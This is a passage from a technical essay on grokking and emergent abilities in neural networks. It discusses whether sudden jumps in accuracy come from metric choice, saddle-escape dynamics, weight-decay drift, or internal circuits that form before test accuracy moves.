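Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using the four sizes then available, from 350 million to 175 billion weights. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, the models seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when scored by accuracy. The same outputs improved smoothly with model size when scored by token edit distance.

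Small test sets also made the jump look more sudden. A model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more questions, every model in the family scored above chance, even when measured by accuracy.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible sudden abilities. In a list of such abilities compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases came from two metrics. One is exact string match, and the other gives a point when the correct option has the highest probability, which is how grokking experiments measure test accuracy. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics, since the most common metrics would tend to account for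 the most cases in any such list.

A more direct test used LaMDA, a family of Google language models whose outputs on these tasks were public. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored tasks on which LaMDA seemed to improve suddenly, using the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. The sudden improvements disappeared. The researchers also produced sudden improvements deliberately, through their choice of metric. Networks trained to compress and rebuild photographs improved steadily with size, but the number of photographs they rebuilt to within a fixed error jumped.

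Schaeffer and colleagues state in their paper that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some previously claimed ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI): "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) interprets the argument narrowly. On this reading, people can keep using all-or-nothing metrics, but unpredictability is no longer a reason to call an ability emergent if another metric makes it predictable.

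### Tipping points under continuous metrics

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, metrics that give partial credit for text resembling the correct answer, and the abilities still appeared suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues replied, without addressing BLEURT, that partial credit doesn't make a metric proportional to the error rate. BLEU multiplies together the match rates for runs of one, two, three and four words, so an output with no matching run of four words can score zero. In their simulations, both BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error per token rose from 5% to 10%.

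Du, Zeng and colleagues provided stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained language models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to 3 trillion tokens, and tested them on 12 sets of questions at regular points during training. When they plotted performance against training loss instead of model size or training time, the three models fell on the same curve for each set of questions.

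On eight of the sets, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which contained exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved. When Du and colleagues rescored the two exam sets with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, improvement still began at the same loss.

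The Brier score did improve before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues argue that this improvement didn't reflect knowledge. Lower Brier scores are better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only scores below 0.75 count as progress. Du and colleagues suspect that the smooth LaMDA curves have the same flaw, because they estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing.

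This result is a counterexample to the claim that tipping points always disappear under continuous metrics. It bears more directly on grokking than the comparison of GPT-3 models does, because Du and colleagues followed individual networks during training. But they found a corner in the curve, where performance stops being flat and "gradually climbs". This resembles the onset of a continuous transition more than a jump between two states. There may also be slow progress in the flat part. With about 14,000 questions in the English examination set, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 0.4 percentage points, so smaller gains would not be visible. They tested continuous metrics on only two of the four sets with a tipping point, both multiple-choice.

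More recent work mostly accepts the warning about metrics but doesn't treat it as settling the question. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but that other discontinuities remain, including results that split into two groups across random starting points. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* calls the criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues foundational, so it looks for abrupt changes in continuous internal statistics. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends distinguishing a scoring threshold from a change in what the network computes by holding the prompts fixed and comparing continuous scores, learning curves and probes of the mechanism across model sizes and random starting points.

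### When the steep metric is the one that matters

Other critics accept the mathematics but question its importance. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety argues that the nonlinear metric is often the one that matters. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. If a dangerous task requires thirty correct steps in a row, the ability to complete it really does appear over a narrow range of p, even if p rises slowly.

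Smooth metrics can also give high scores to wrong answers. If a model adds 4,512 and 3,689 but fails to carry into the hundreds column, it gets 8,101 instead of 8,201. Only one digit is wrong, so the answer earns most of the credit under token edit distance. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar problem with a word-unscrambling task, where token edit distance correlates only weakly with exact match, which is probably the result people want to know.

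People who think the network improves smoothly can accept all of this, because their claim is about the network, not about which results are useful. Their argument also helps with forecasting. In the bell-curve example with s = 0.1, accuracy at step 3,000 is practically zero, but the mean margin is −0.4 and rising by 0.0002 per step. Anyone who tracks the margin can predict that accuracy will pass 50% at step 5,000. Forecasts for real tasks are harder. The formula p^L assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true, and *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling* warns that converting a smooth score back into exact match can be too noisy to be useful.

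### Test loss in modular arithmetic

The most serious problem with explaining grokking purely by the metric is that test loss often falls sharply too. In Nanda and colleagues' addition runs, test loss stayed high for thousands of steps, then dropped steeply around the time accuracy rose. The argument about language models relies on loss declining smoothly, which it didn't do in these runs.

Unlike accuracy, loss can't magnify the movement of the scores. The loss on one example is

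ln(1 + Σ e^(−gⱼ))

where gⱼ is the correct answer's score minus the score of wrong answer j, and the sum runs over all the wrong answers. If none of these gaps changes by more than 0.01 in a step, the loss can't change by more than 0.01 either. Accuracy has no such limit, because it can go from 0 to 100% in one step if the margins are bunched tightly enough just below zero. A steep fall in test loss is therefore evidence that the scores themselves are moving quickly.

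However, the loss can change without any learning. Suppose a network confidently gives wrong answers to most test sums. If weight decay halves all its scores, its loss on those sums also drops by roughly half, but its answers stay the same. Only a fall below 4.7, the loss from guessing evenly among 113 answers, requires some knowledge of the right ones. Du and colleagues make the same point about the Brier score.

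Test loss in successful runs falls well below 4.7. In runs where it is still falling steeply at that stage, the cut-off at zero margin can't be the whole explanation, and the margins must have sped up. That rules out drift at constant speed, as in the bell-curve example. But fast movement can still be continuous, and it doesn't by itself show that the network has passed from one stable state to another.

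## How smooth training dynamics produce long plateaus and fast rises

Even when training follows smooth equations and the metric has no cut-off, a network's scores can change quickly after a long plateau. Some parts of a network grow like a bacterial colony that doubles every hour. The colony takes as long to grow from a thousand cells to a million as from a million to a billion, but an observer may notice only the second stretch.

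### One mode of a two-layer linear network

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how linear networks train. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix and then multiplies the result by another. Its output is a linear function of its input, but its training is nonlinear because the gradient for each layer depends on the other layer's weights.

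Saxe and colleagues split the task into modes. Each mode links one pattern in the inputs to one pattern in the outputs, and a number s gives the strength of that link in the training data. Suppose the first layer carries a mode with weight a and the second layer carries it with weight b. The network's own version of the link then has strength ab, and training reduces the error (s − ab)²/2. If the modes don't interact, gradient descent gives

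da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The mode grows slowly at first because u is small, and slowly at the end because s − u is small. From a starting value u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

The mode reaches half its final strength at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). It takes ln(81)/(2s), or about 2.2/s, to go from 10% to 90%, wherever it started. For s = 1, the times are:

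| Starting value u₀ | Half-way time | Time from 10% to 90% | Ratio of rise to half-way time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.45 | 2.20 | 0.64 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 6.91 | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| 10⁻¹² | 13.82 | 2.20 | 0.16 |

A smaller positive initial value u₀ moves the curve to the right in training time without changing its shape, so the rise stays equally smooth. The rise looks steeper only if we rescale the time axis so that the halfway point always falls in the same place. On that axis, the curve approaches a step as u₀ goes to zero. If u₀ is exactly zero, the mode never grows.

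With s = 1 and a small initial strength u, the squared error drops from 90% to 10% of its initial value in about 1.8 units of time, however long the plateau lasted. This fast drop doesn't depend on a threshold in the metric. The network's weights also speed up. From u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the weights a and b reach a peak speed about 385 times their initial speed, and u grows about 250,000 times faster at the half-way point than at the start.

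A different choice of measure can still remove the fast rise. The quantity ln(u/(s − u)) increases at the constant rate 2s throughout training, so tracking it shows progress during the plateau and makes it possible to predict the rise. But the network's output depends on u, not on this logarithm, and the output does change quickly.

The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs, squared error and a special choice of starting weights. To see how much these conditions matter, Saxe and colleagues simulated a linear network with small random starting weights and a nonlinear network with a smooth S-shaped function in its middle layer. Both learned to match 32 input patterns to sets of 1,000 features. The solution described both networks reasonably well, though Saxe and colleagues warn that how well it fits the nonlinear one probably depends on the task. Stronger modes appeared first, since the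 time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its strength, s.

### Leaving one saddle for the next

The plateau arises near the point a = b = 0, where the gradient is zero. The loss falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs, so the point is a *saddle* rather than a minimum. A network that starts near a saddle moves slowly because the gradient is small, and it speeds up as it moves away.

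More layers make the plateau longer. With three layers of weights instead of two, the equation for equal weights becomes du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u). For s = 1 and u₀ = 10⁻⁶, the halfway time increases from about 7 units to about 99, while the rise from 10% to 90% still takes about 2 units.

Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, multiplied random starting weights by a factor α and let α shrink towards zero. The time to escape the saddle grows like −ln α for two layers and like α^(−(L−2)) for L > 2 layers. If time is measured from the moment of escape, however, the path of the weights approaches a fixed smooth curve, apart from a rotation of the hidden layers that doesn't affect the output. The proof assumes that the task has a single strongest mode. It guarantees this behaviour with probability 1 for up to three layers and at least one half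 for deeper networks.

Along this curve the network has in effect learned one mode, and it approaches a second saddle, where it could improve by adding another. Jacot and colleagues conjecture that it continues from saddle to saddle, gaining a mode each time, but they proved only the first stage. A network might approach a later saddle from a direction that makes escape harder, and in deeper networks the landscape around later saddles is also more complicated. When they trained a four-layer network to fit a 10 × 10 matrix made of three modes, the loss did show three plateaus.

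Nonlinear networks can behave similarly. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) cites experiments in which deep ReLU networks passed through several plateaus, but notes that earlier theories of deep nonlinear networks assumed these networks were equivalent to linear ones.

Jacot and colleagues found a true threshold in how the variance of the starting weights scales with the network's width. They set the variance to w^(−γ), where w is the width, and let w go to infinity. The network then starts very close to a perfect fit and far from any saddle if γ is below 1, but very close to a saddle and far from a perfect fit if γ is above 1. When they trained networks to complete a 30 × 30 matrix from a fifth of its entries, the test error was high below the threshold and near zero above it, and the change became sharper as the width increased. Because γ is set before training, this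 threshold is separate from the fast rise within a single run.

Escape from a saddle can't fully explain grokking, at least in this simple form. In these models, the training loss plateaus along with the test loss. In grokking, the training loss has already fallen almost to zero before the long wait for test accuracy to rise, so its gradient barely moves the weights and something else must be moving them.

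### Slow drift after the fit

Weight decay can provide that force. For example, a network might have only two weights and a training loss of (w₁ − 1)²/2. The weight w₂ has no effect on the training examples but distorts the answers to test examples. Training brings w₁ close to 1 within a few units of time. Only weight decay acts on w₂, which shrinks like e^(−λt), where λ is the strength of the decay.

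Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a much more general version. They considered weights that follow

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw

where F is the training loss. A network with more weights than it needs can fit the training data in infinitely many ways, which typically form a continuous surface in weight space, called a manifold. When λ is very small, the weights first move almost as they would without weight decay, until they reach this surface. At times of order 1/λ, they then drift along the surface in the direction that reduces the sum of squared weights fastest. The training loss stays near its minimum throughout the drift.

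The proof requires that the training loss is smooth and that the weights stay bounded when there is no weight decay. The surface must also be smooth and consist of local minima, and the loss must curve upwards at no less than some fixed rate in every direction off it. ReLU networks don't have a smooth loss. The requirement that the weights stay bounded excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because without weight decay the weights would keep growing as the network became more confident. The standard modular addition experiment is such a task, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

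The theorem also doesn't guarantee better answers on new examples, as Boursier and colleagues acknowledge. The drift lowers the weight norm (the overall size of the weights), and networks with smaller weights often generalise better, but not always.

Boursier and colleagues tested the idea on a 20 × 20 matrix made of three modes, using half its entries as training data and λ = 0.001. The training loss fell quickly, and by about t = 1 the network had learned large values for many modes. From about t = 100, all but three of these began to fade, and by about t = 10,000 the network had recovered the original matrix. A ReLU network with 100 hidden units behaved similarly when learning a simple bent curve from ten points. It fitted the points by t = 1, but its predictions between them became good only around t = 100,000, after the weight norm had fallen.

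The improvement in these experiments comes late but is not especially abrupt. In the matrix task, the recovery lasted up to about a hundred times as long as the wait before it. If the test loss in the two-weight example is proportional to w₂², it falls like e^(−2λt), which is steepest at the start. On a logarithmic time axis with λ = 0.001, the same curve looks flat until about t = 10 and falls mostly between t = 100 and t = 2,000. Drift therefore explains why generalisation comes late, but a steep rise on an ordinary axis requires something else, such as a cut-off in the metric or a sharp bend in the surface.

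If we measure time in units of 1/λ and let the weight decay λ go to zero, the first phase, in which the network quickly fits the training data, shrinks to an instant, so the weights jump at time zero. They then drift continuously, so the later generalisation is smooth.

The order of limits matters, as it does for Batterman's magnets. If the weight decay λ goes to zero before training time goes to infinity, the weights stay where the first phase left them, but if training time goes to infinity first, they finish the drift, however weak the decay. Boursier and colleagues say that grokking occurs when the two orders give different results.

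### Large starting weights and a sharper change

A late change can be sharp in a different limit. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied smooth networks in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L, for some fixed L. They multiplied the starting weights by a factor α and let α go to infinity, while the weight decay λ shrank as a power of α.

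When the weights are large, tiny changes in their direction alter the output enough to fit the training data. The direction therefore hardly changes, and the network acts like a linear model with fixed features, which may generalise badly. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the weights roughly in proportion to αe^(−λt), which reaches 1 at t = (ln α)/λ. Around then, fitting the data requires larger changes in direction, and the network moves towards a solution that fits the data with small weights.

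Lyu and colleagues proved that for any fixed c between 0 and 1, however small, and large enough α, the network still computes the early solution at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ. By time (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, it has at some point come close to a solution that meets the basic conditions for having the smallest weights. They couldn't prove in general that this solution does have the smallest weights.

As α grows, the change becomes sharper only relative to the wait before it. The factor αe^(−λt) takes about 4.6/λ units of time to fall from 10 to 0.1, whatever the value of α. The wait until it reaches 1 is also about 4.6/λ for α = 100, but about 23/λ for α = 10¹⁰. By this rough calculation, the window in which the network changes stays the same length as α grows but takes up a smaller share of the run, as the rise did in the two-layer linear network.

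This also explains why Boursier and colleagues can get a smooth late change while Lyu and colleagues get a step. Boursier and colleagues kept the starting weights fixed as λ went to zero, while Lyu and colleagues made them infinitely large and rescaled time to match. A finite network has neither infinitely large starting weights nor infinitely weak weight decay, so neither limit settles whether its late change is really a jump.

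The proof concerns which solution the network finds, and how accurate that solution is on test data depends on the task. In one experiment, the training set had 256 examples, each with 100,000 inputs, of which only three mattered. The early solution needs on the order of 3 × 100,000 examples to generalise, while the late one, which favours using few inputs, needs on the order of 3² × ln(100,000), or about 100. Test accuracy stayed poor for a long time and then rose sharply to 100%.

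Lyu and colleagues then designed a task that suits the early solution instead. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data, but after much more training its test accuracy fell suddenly to nearly 50%. They called this "misgrokking". The same shift in the weights can evidently raise or lower test accuracy, so a sudden change doesn't always mean the network has learned the right rule.

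In tasks with numerical answers, the late change also appears in test loss. Lyu and colleagues trained a model to fill in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. Their theory predicts that the model at first puts zero in every missing cell. The training loss reached its minimum within about ten steps, but the test loss dropped sharply only after about a million. The formula (ln α)/λ gives about 230,000 steps with their settings, which is within a factor of about four of the observed time, even though α was only 10.

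Modular addition showed the same pattern. A two-layer ReLU network trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97 fitted that data within a million steps, and its test accuracy jumped after roughly ten times as many steps. Larger starting weights or weaker decay delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalised eventually, but more gradually, which suggests that the steady shrinking of the weights makes the jump steeper as well as affecting when it happens.

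### Laws for the length of the delay

If weight decay has to shrink the weights from one size to another, the delay should depend on the logarithm of the ratio between the sizes. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that, up to a constant factor,

delay ≈ (1/γ) · ln(V_mem/V_post)

Here V is the sum of squared weights, measured when the network has memorised the training set and again after it has grokked. V shrinks by a fraction γ at each step, and γ is roughly proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, so doubling either should halve the delay.

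They tested this in 293 runs, 258 of them on modular addition. The predicted dependence on weight decay and on the learning rate fitted well, with R² values of 0.97 and 0.92 respectively. Another 15 runs used sparse parity, a bit-counting task like that of Miller and colleagues. In those runs the weights were larger at the end than at memorisation, and there was no delay, as the law predicts.

The law predicts individual runs less well. Ten runs with identical settings but different random starts had an average delay of 1,000 steps, against an average prediction of 1,251. But the run with the longest predicted delay, 1,368 steps, had an actual delay of only 800, and predicted and actual delays were almost uncorrelated across the ten runs. Some of this scatter may come from coarse measurement, since all the recorded times are multiples of 200 steps.

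Truong and colleagues' explanation of the shrinking rate is also doubtful. V fell by about 0.14% per step, which they compare with a weight decay of 0.1% per step to conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinking. But V is a sum of squares, so it would fall by about 0.2% per step if every weight shrank by 0.1%. The measured rate is therefore slower than weight decay alone would produce, perhaps because the training gradient still counteracts the decay of some weights.

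Their theory also assumes that the network behaves almost linearly near a perfect fit. They estimate that this formally requires a width well above 2,000, but their transformer had a width of 128. They argue that the good fit to exponential shrinking compensates for the small width.

Truong and colleagues call grokking a phase transition, but their measurements give little evidence of one in the physicist's sense. In the ten repeated runs, V followed a smooth exponential curve from memorisation to grokking. The law also predicts when test accuracy will pass 99%, but not how steeply it will rise. Truong and colleagues argue that a delay requires the weights to be larger at memorisation than after grokking. This can hold only for training with weight decay, because the linear students of Levi and colleagues grokked without it.

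*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that, for a given task and strength of weight decay, networks grokked at nearly the same weight norm, within about 3%, even when different learning rates changed the time to grok by a factor of about four. This makes the norm a plausible control parameter for a transition during training. However, no single norm controlled the timing in networks with LayerNorm, a common component that rescales the values inside the network.

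If a critical norm existed, the delay should grow without limit near it, as the rolling ball's delay did near its critical tilt. In the range of norms that *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* covers, a higher norm made grokking later but never prevented it, and the delay showed no sign of becoming infinite at a finite norm. A critical norm may still exist outside that range.

### Which reading the smooth models support

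The weights in these models follow continuous paths throughout training, which partly supports the smooth reading. But the models don't support the claim that abruptness always comes from the metric. In the two-layer linear network, both the weights and the loss speed up, so the fast rise would remain if a continuous score replaced accuracy. The late drop in test loss on the multiplication table doesn't depend on an accuracy threshold either.

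In these models, the network is already moving during the plateau, so it leaves without crossing a barrier and without any stable state disappearing. The saddle at a = b = 0 is unstable from the start and doesn't change when the network leaves it. A memorising solution with zero training gradient isn't stationary under weight decay, because the decay keeps shrinking the weights.

Experimenters can distinguish some of these mechanisms by lengthening the plateau and measuring whether the rise lengthens too. In the two-layer linear network, a smaller u₀ lengthens the plateau but not the rise, while a weaker mode lengthens both in nearly the same proportion. In the mechanism of Lyu and colleagues, weaker weight decay should lengthen both, but larger starting weights should mainly lengthen the plateau. In the bit-counting runs of Miller and colleagues, longer delays came with slower rises, which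 resembles the cases where both lengthen.

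## What internal measurements show before accuracy moves

While test accuracy is flat, a network may be making no progress or may be building the mechanism it will later use. Researchers distinguish these cases with *progress measures*, numbers computed from the network's internals that track a mechanism as it forms. These measures are most convincing when researchers already know what the finished mechanism is.

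### An addition circuit that forms early

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how their one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. With k = 1, the number 60 is 60/113 of a turn and 70 is 70/113 of a turn. Together they make 130/113 of a turn, which ends at the same place as 17/113 of a turn. This is correct because 60 + 70 equals 17 modulo 113.

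The first layer turns a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The middle layers multiply these together to find the position of the sum, using

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching formula for the sine. The output layer then gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

With a single frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer about 2.6.

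Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions in the middle layer that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than giving every answer equal probability.

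They then applied similar deletions to the network at earlier points in training. For both of their main progress measures, they write the scores for all 12,769 sums as a combination of waves in a and b. For *restricted loss*, they keep only a constant and the waves that the finished circuit uses, then compute the loss. It is low when the circuit can answer on its own. For *excluded loss*, they remove only the key frequencies and compute the loss on the training set. It is low when the network can still answer the training sums without the circuit, presumably from memory.

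| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

Test accuracy jumps during clean-up, after the circuit has formed. Until then, leftover memorised material spoils the answers to test sums. Nanda and colleagues think weight decay removes this material because the circuit can fit the training data with smaller weights.

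A rough calculation supports them. Once the circuit solves the training sums, the training gradient no longer maintains the weights that store memorised answers. At this run's decay rate, those weights would shrink to about 1% of their original size over the 4,600 steps of clean-up.

### Progress that the loss does not register

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found similar early progress in a search problem, so the progress in the addition network may not be peculiar to transformers or to memorisation. Each input is a list of n random signs, +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k signs matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess that identifies only two of the three relevant signs predicts the label no better than chance.

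Many kinds of small network solved this task, nearly all after a long plateau. Most runs used fresh examples at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorise. When Barak and colleagues instead used a small fixed training set and weight decay, the network grokked.

"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" tests whether training simply searches at random until it hits the right signs. A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any particular later one, so some runs should finish almost immediately, but none of a million runs did. Runs that shared their starting weights but saw different examples also took similar times, which suggests that the starting weights largely determine when the jump comes.

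From the first step, the gradient weakly distinguishes relevant inputs from irrelevant ones. Suppose the label is the product of k of the n input signs, and a single ReLU unit starts with all its weights at 1. The average gradient for each weight depends on how strongly the label times that weight's input sign correlates with the majority vote of all the signs. Multiplying the label by a relevant sign cancels that sign and leaves a product of k − 1 signs, while multiplying by an irrelevant sign gives a product of k + 1. For even k, the shorter product correlates more strongly with the majority, so relevant weights get a slightly larger gradient. The difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples.

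Barak and colleagues also proved that smooth training can produce the plateau in an idealised network. It divides the inputs into k groups with one relevant sign each, computes a weighted sum within each group, and multiplies the sums. If all weights start at 1 and k = 3, the irrelevant weights stay where they are on average, and each relevant weight v obeys

dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t)

Suppose each group has 10,000 inputs. The irrelevant signs then add noise of about 100 to each sum, which is much larger than v for most of the run. The error is still about 49% at t = 0.97 but drops to 10% by t = 0.994, while 1/v falls at a constant rate throughout.

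One measure of progress in ordinary networks is the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. In experiments, it grew gradually during the plateau and distinguished networks learning the task from networks trained on noise. Unlike restricted loss, it can be calculated without knowing which inputs matter.

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) used a kernel machine instead of a neural network. A kernel machine predicts the output for a new input by comparing that input with the training examples. The researchers fit it exactly to those examples by direct calculation, without gradient descent. After each fit, their algorithm measures which directions in the input affect the output most, stretches the inputs along those directions, and fits again. A matrix of these sensitivities serves as the learned features.

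On arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round. For about the first eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss didn't improve. Then accuracy rose quickly to 100% and test loss fell. The loss on the correct answer's output followed the same curve, so averaging over 61 outputs hadn't hidden any improvement in that output.

The feature matrix had been changing throughout. For addition, a key block of the matrix approached a *circulant* pattern, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. Mallinar and colleagues measured the block's distance from this pattern as the variation along its wrapped diagonals, divided by its squared size. This distance shrank almost linearly over the first ten rounds.

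They also tested whether the pattern matters. An ordinary kernel machine generalised without any feature learning once they transformed its inputs with a random matrix of this kind. The same transformation helped neural networks. With 17.5% of the table as training data, networks with transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while those with ordinary inputs had not reached it after 3,000.

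Mallinar and colleagues conclude that a general explanation of grokking can't depend on weight size or on any particular optimiser. That seems right, but networks may still grok through shrinking weights even if kernel machines don't. The kernel result is also weak evidence on whether small steps add up smoothly, since a run lasts about 30 rounds and one round can change the matrix a lot. In their neural networks, the circulant measure started to improve after a delay for addition and subtraction, but without one for multiplication and division.

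### Good features and a biased final layer

If useful features form early, something must stop the network from using them on test examples. In the addition network, the obstacle was leftover memorised material. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, looked for a more general explanation by splitting networks into an *encoder*, which is every layer before the last and turns an input into a representation, and a *readout*, the last layer, which turns that representation into scores.

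To judge the encoder without relying on the readout, the researchers projected its representations into a random space with fewer dimensions. They then found the fewest dimensions at which flat boundaries could still separate the answers at least half the time. A lower number means the encoder has sorted the inputs more cleanly.

The measured number fell before test accuracy began to rise in every combination of network and task. The tasks were addition modulo 113, the composition of permutations, and the product-of-signs task. This early drop made up roughly 20 to 80% of the total drop on training examples and 5 to 50% on test examples.

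Chou and colleagues take this as evidence against the "lazy-to-rich" account of Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, at least on a strict reading, in which features stay nearly fixed until grokking begins. The result does contradict that reading. But at the bottom of the second range, only 5% of the improvement on test examples came before the jump, which makes it hard to call the change gradual. To judge how gradual it was, one would also need to compare the share of improvement in each phase with the share of training steps that phase took up.

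Chou and colleagues measured how well the representations would steer updates of the last layer, the readout, towards the correct labels, separately for training and test examples. The gap in favour of training examples was typically largest between the end of memorisation and the start of the jump in test accuracy, and it closed as the network grokked. In comparison runs without grokking, the gap was much smaller. The readout seems to fit the training examples before the encoder has learned better representations.

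The same measurements cast doubt on a well-known case of grokking, which Liu and colleagues produced on images of handwritten digits by enlarging the starting weights and using only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. Chou and colleagues found that the encoder got worse early in that run. Under a standard training recipe, the encoder no longer got worse and the delay disappeared. They call the original grokking spurious. The same late rise in accuracy can evidently have different causes inside the network.

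### Smooth parts that depend on each other

Some mechanisms appear abruptly even when researchers measure them directly. An *induction head* is a component of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies what followed it. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, the head makes the network more likely to predict "B". According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that these heads form abruptly while language models are training. The loss drops visibly at about the same time.

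Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, reproduced this drop in a two-layer transformer. The network saw two images with randomly assigned labels, then a third image that matched one of them, and had to give its label. For a while it was right half the time, because it had learned only to choose between the two labels it had seen. Then its loss fell suddenly to almost zero and its accuracy reached 99.99%. Performance on new images improved too, so the delay is a plateau in learning rather than a gap between training and test accuracy.

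All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone achieved about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together. Deleting any of the weaker heads made almost no difference, because the rest made up for the loss.

The sudden drop in loss doesn't come from adding up small contributions from many heads. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time with only one second-layer head active. Every network still learned the task after a sudden drop in loss, though later than the full network and at different times.

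They suggest instead that the drop may come from the interaction of three subcircuits, each of which evolves smoothly. They identified these subcircuits using a method they call clamping, in which they held chosen internal values fixed throughout training and observed how the rest of the circuit developed. One subcircuit copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work had mostly treated as easy.

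This resembles the two-layer linear network of Saxe and colleagues, where each layer learns slowly until the other has grown. If Singh and colleagues are right, the drop in loss is real even though the parts change smoothly.

### Internal measures that change abruptly

Other internal measures change quickly. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, looked at how groups of neurons share information. For n variables, they use the quantity

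Ω = (n − 2)H(all) + Σ [H(j) − H(all except j)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and the sum runs over the variables j. Three copies of one coin toss give Ω = +1, because each copy repeats the others. This is *redundancy*. Now take two separate coin tosses and a third variable that records whether they match. No two of these variables tell us anything about each other, but any two determine the third. This is *synergy*, and here Ω = −1.

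Clauw and colleagues trained a network with 250 hidden neurons on addition modulo 97. They sorted the neurons into ten groups and searched for the combinations with the most synergy and the most redundancy. With strong weight decay, synergy rose rapidly to a peak early in training, then fell as test accuracy improved. With weaker weight decay, synergy peaked early, declined, and then rose rapidly again before the network generalised. Runs with so much weight decay that they never grokked had lower synergy. Clauw and colleagues conclude that grokking is an "emergent phase transition" in which neurons begin to work together.

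Their evidence doesn't establish a phase transition in the physicist's sense. They tested one small architecture with five random starts per setting, and they didn't vary its size or look for two states that can coexist. To test whether the synergistic groups cause generalisation, they trained those groups alone and compared them with the remaining neurons. In the runs with a clear early peak, the difference was "not that large", and they call the findings preliminary. Still, the results show that an internal measure can change rapidly before accuracy moves.

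Measurements of Nanda and colleagues' addition network show a similar contrast. Restricted loss starts to fall thousands of steps before the jump in test accuracy. But they also used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to track how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. It rose sharply during clean-up, while the sum of squared weights fell sharply. A researcher who had plotted only the last two measures would probably have reported a sudden internal change.

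### From a gradual measure to a claim about the jump

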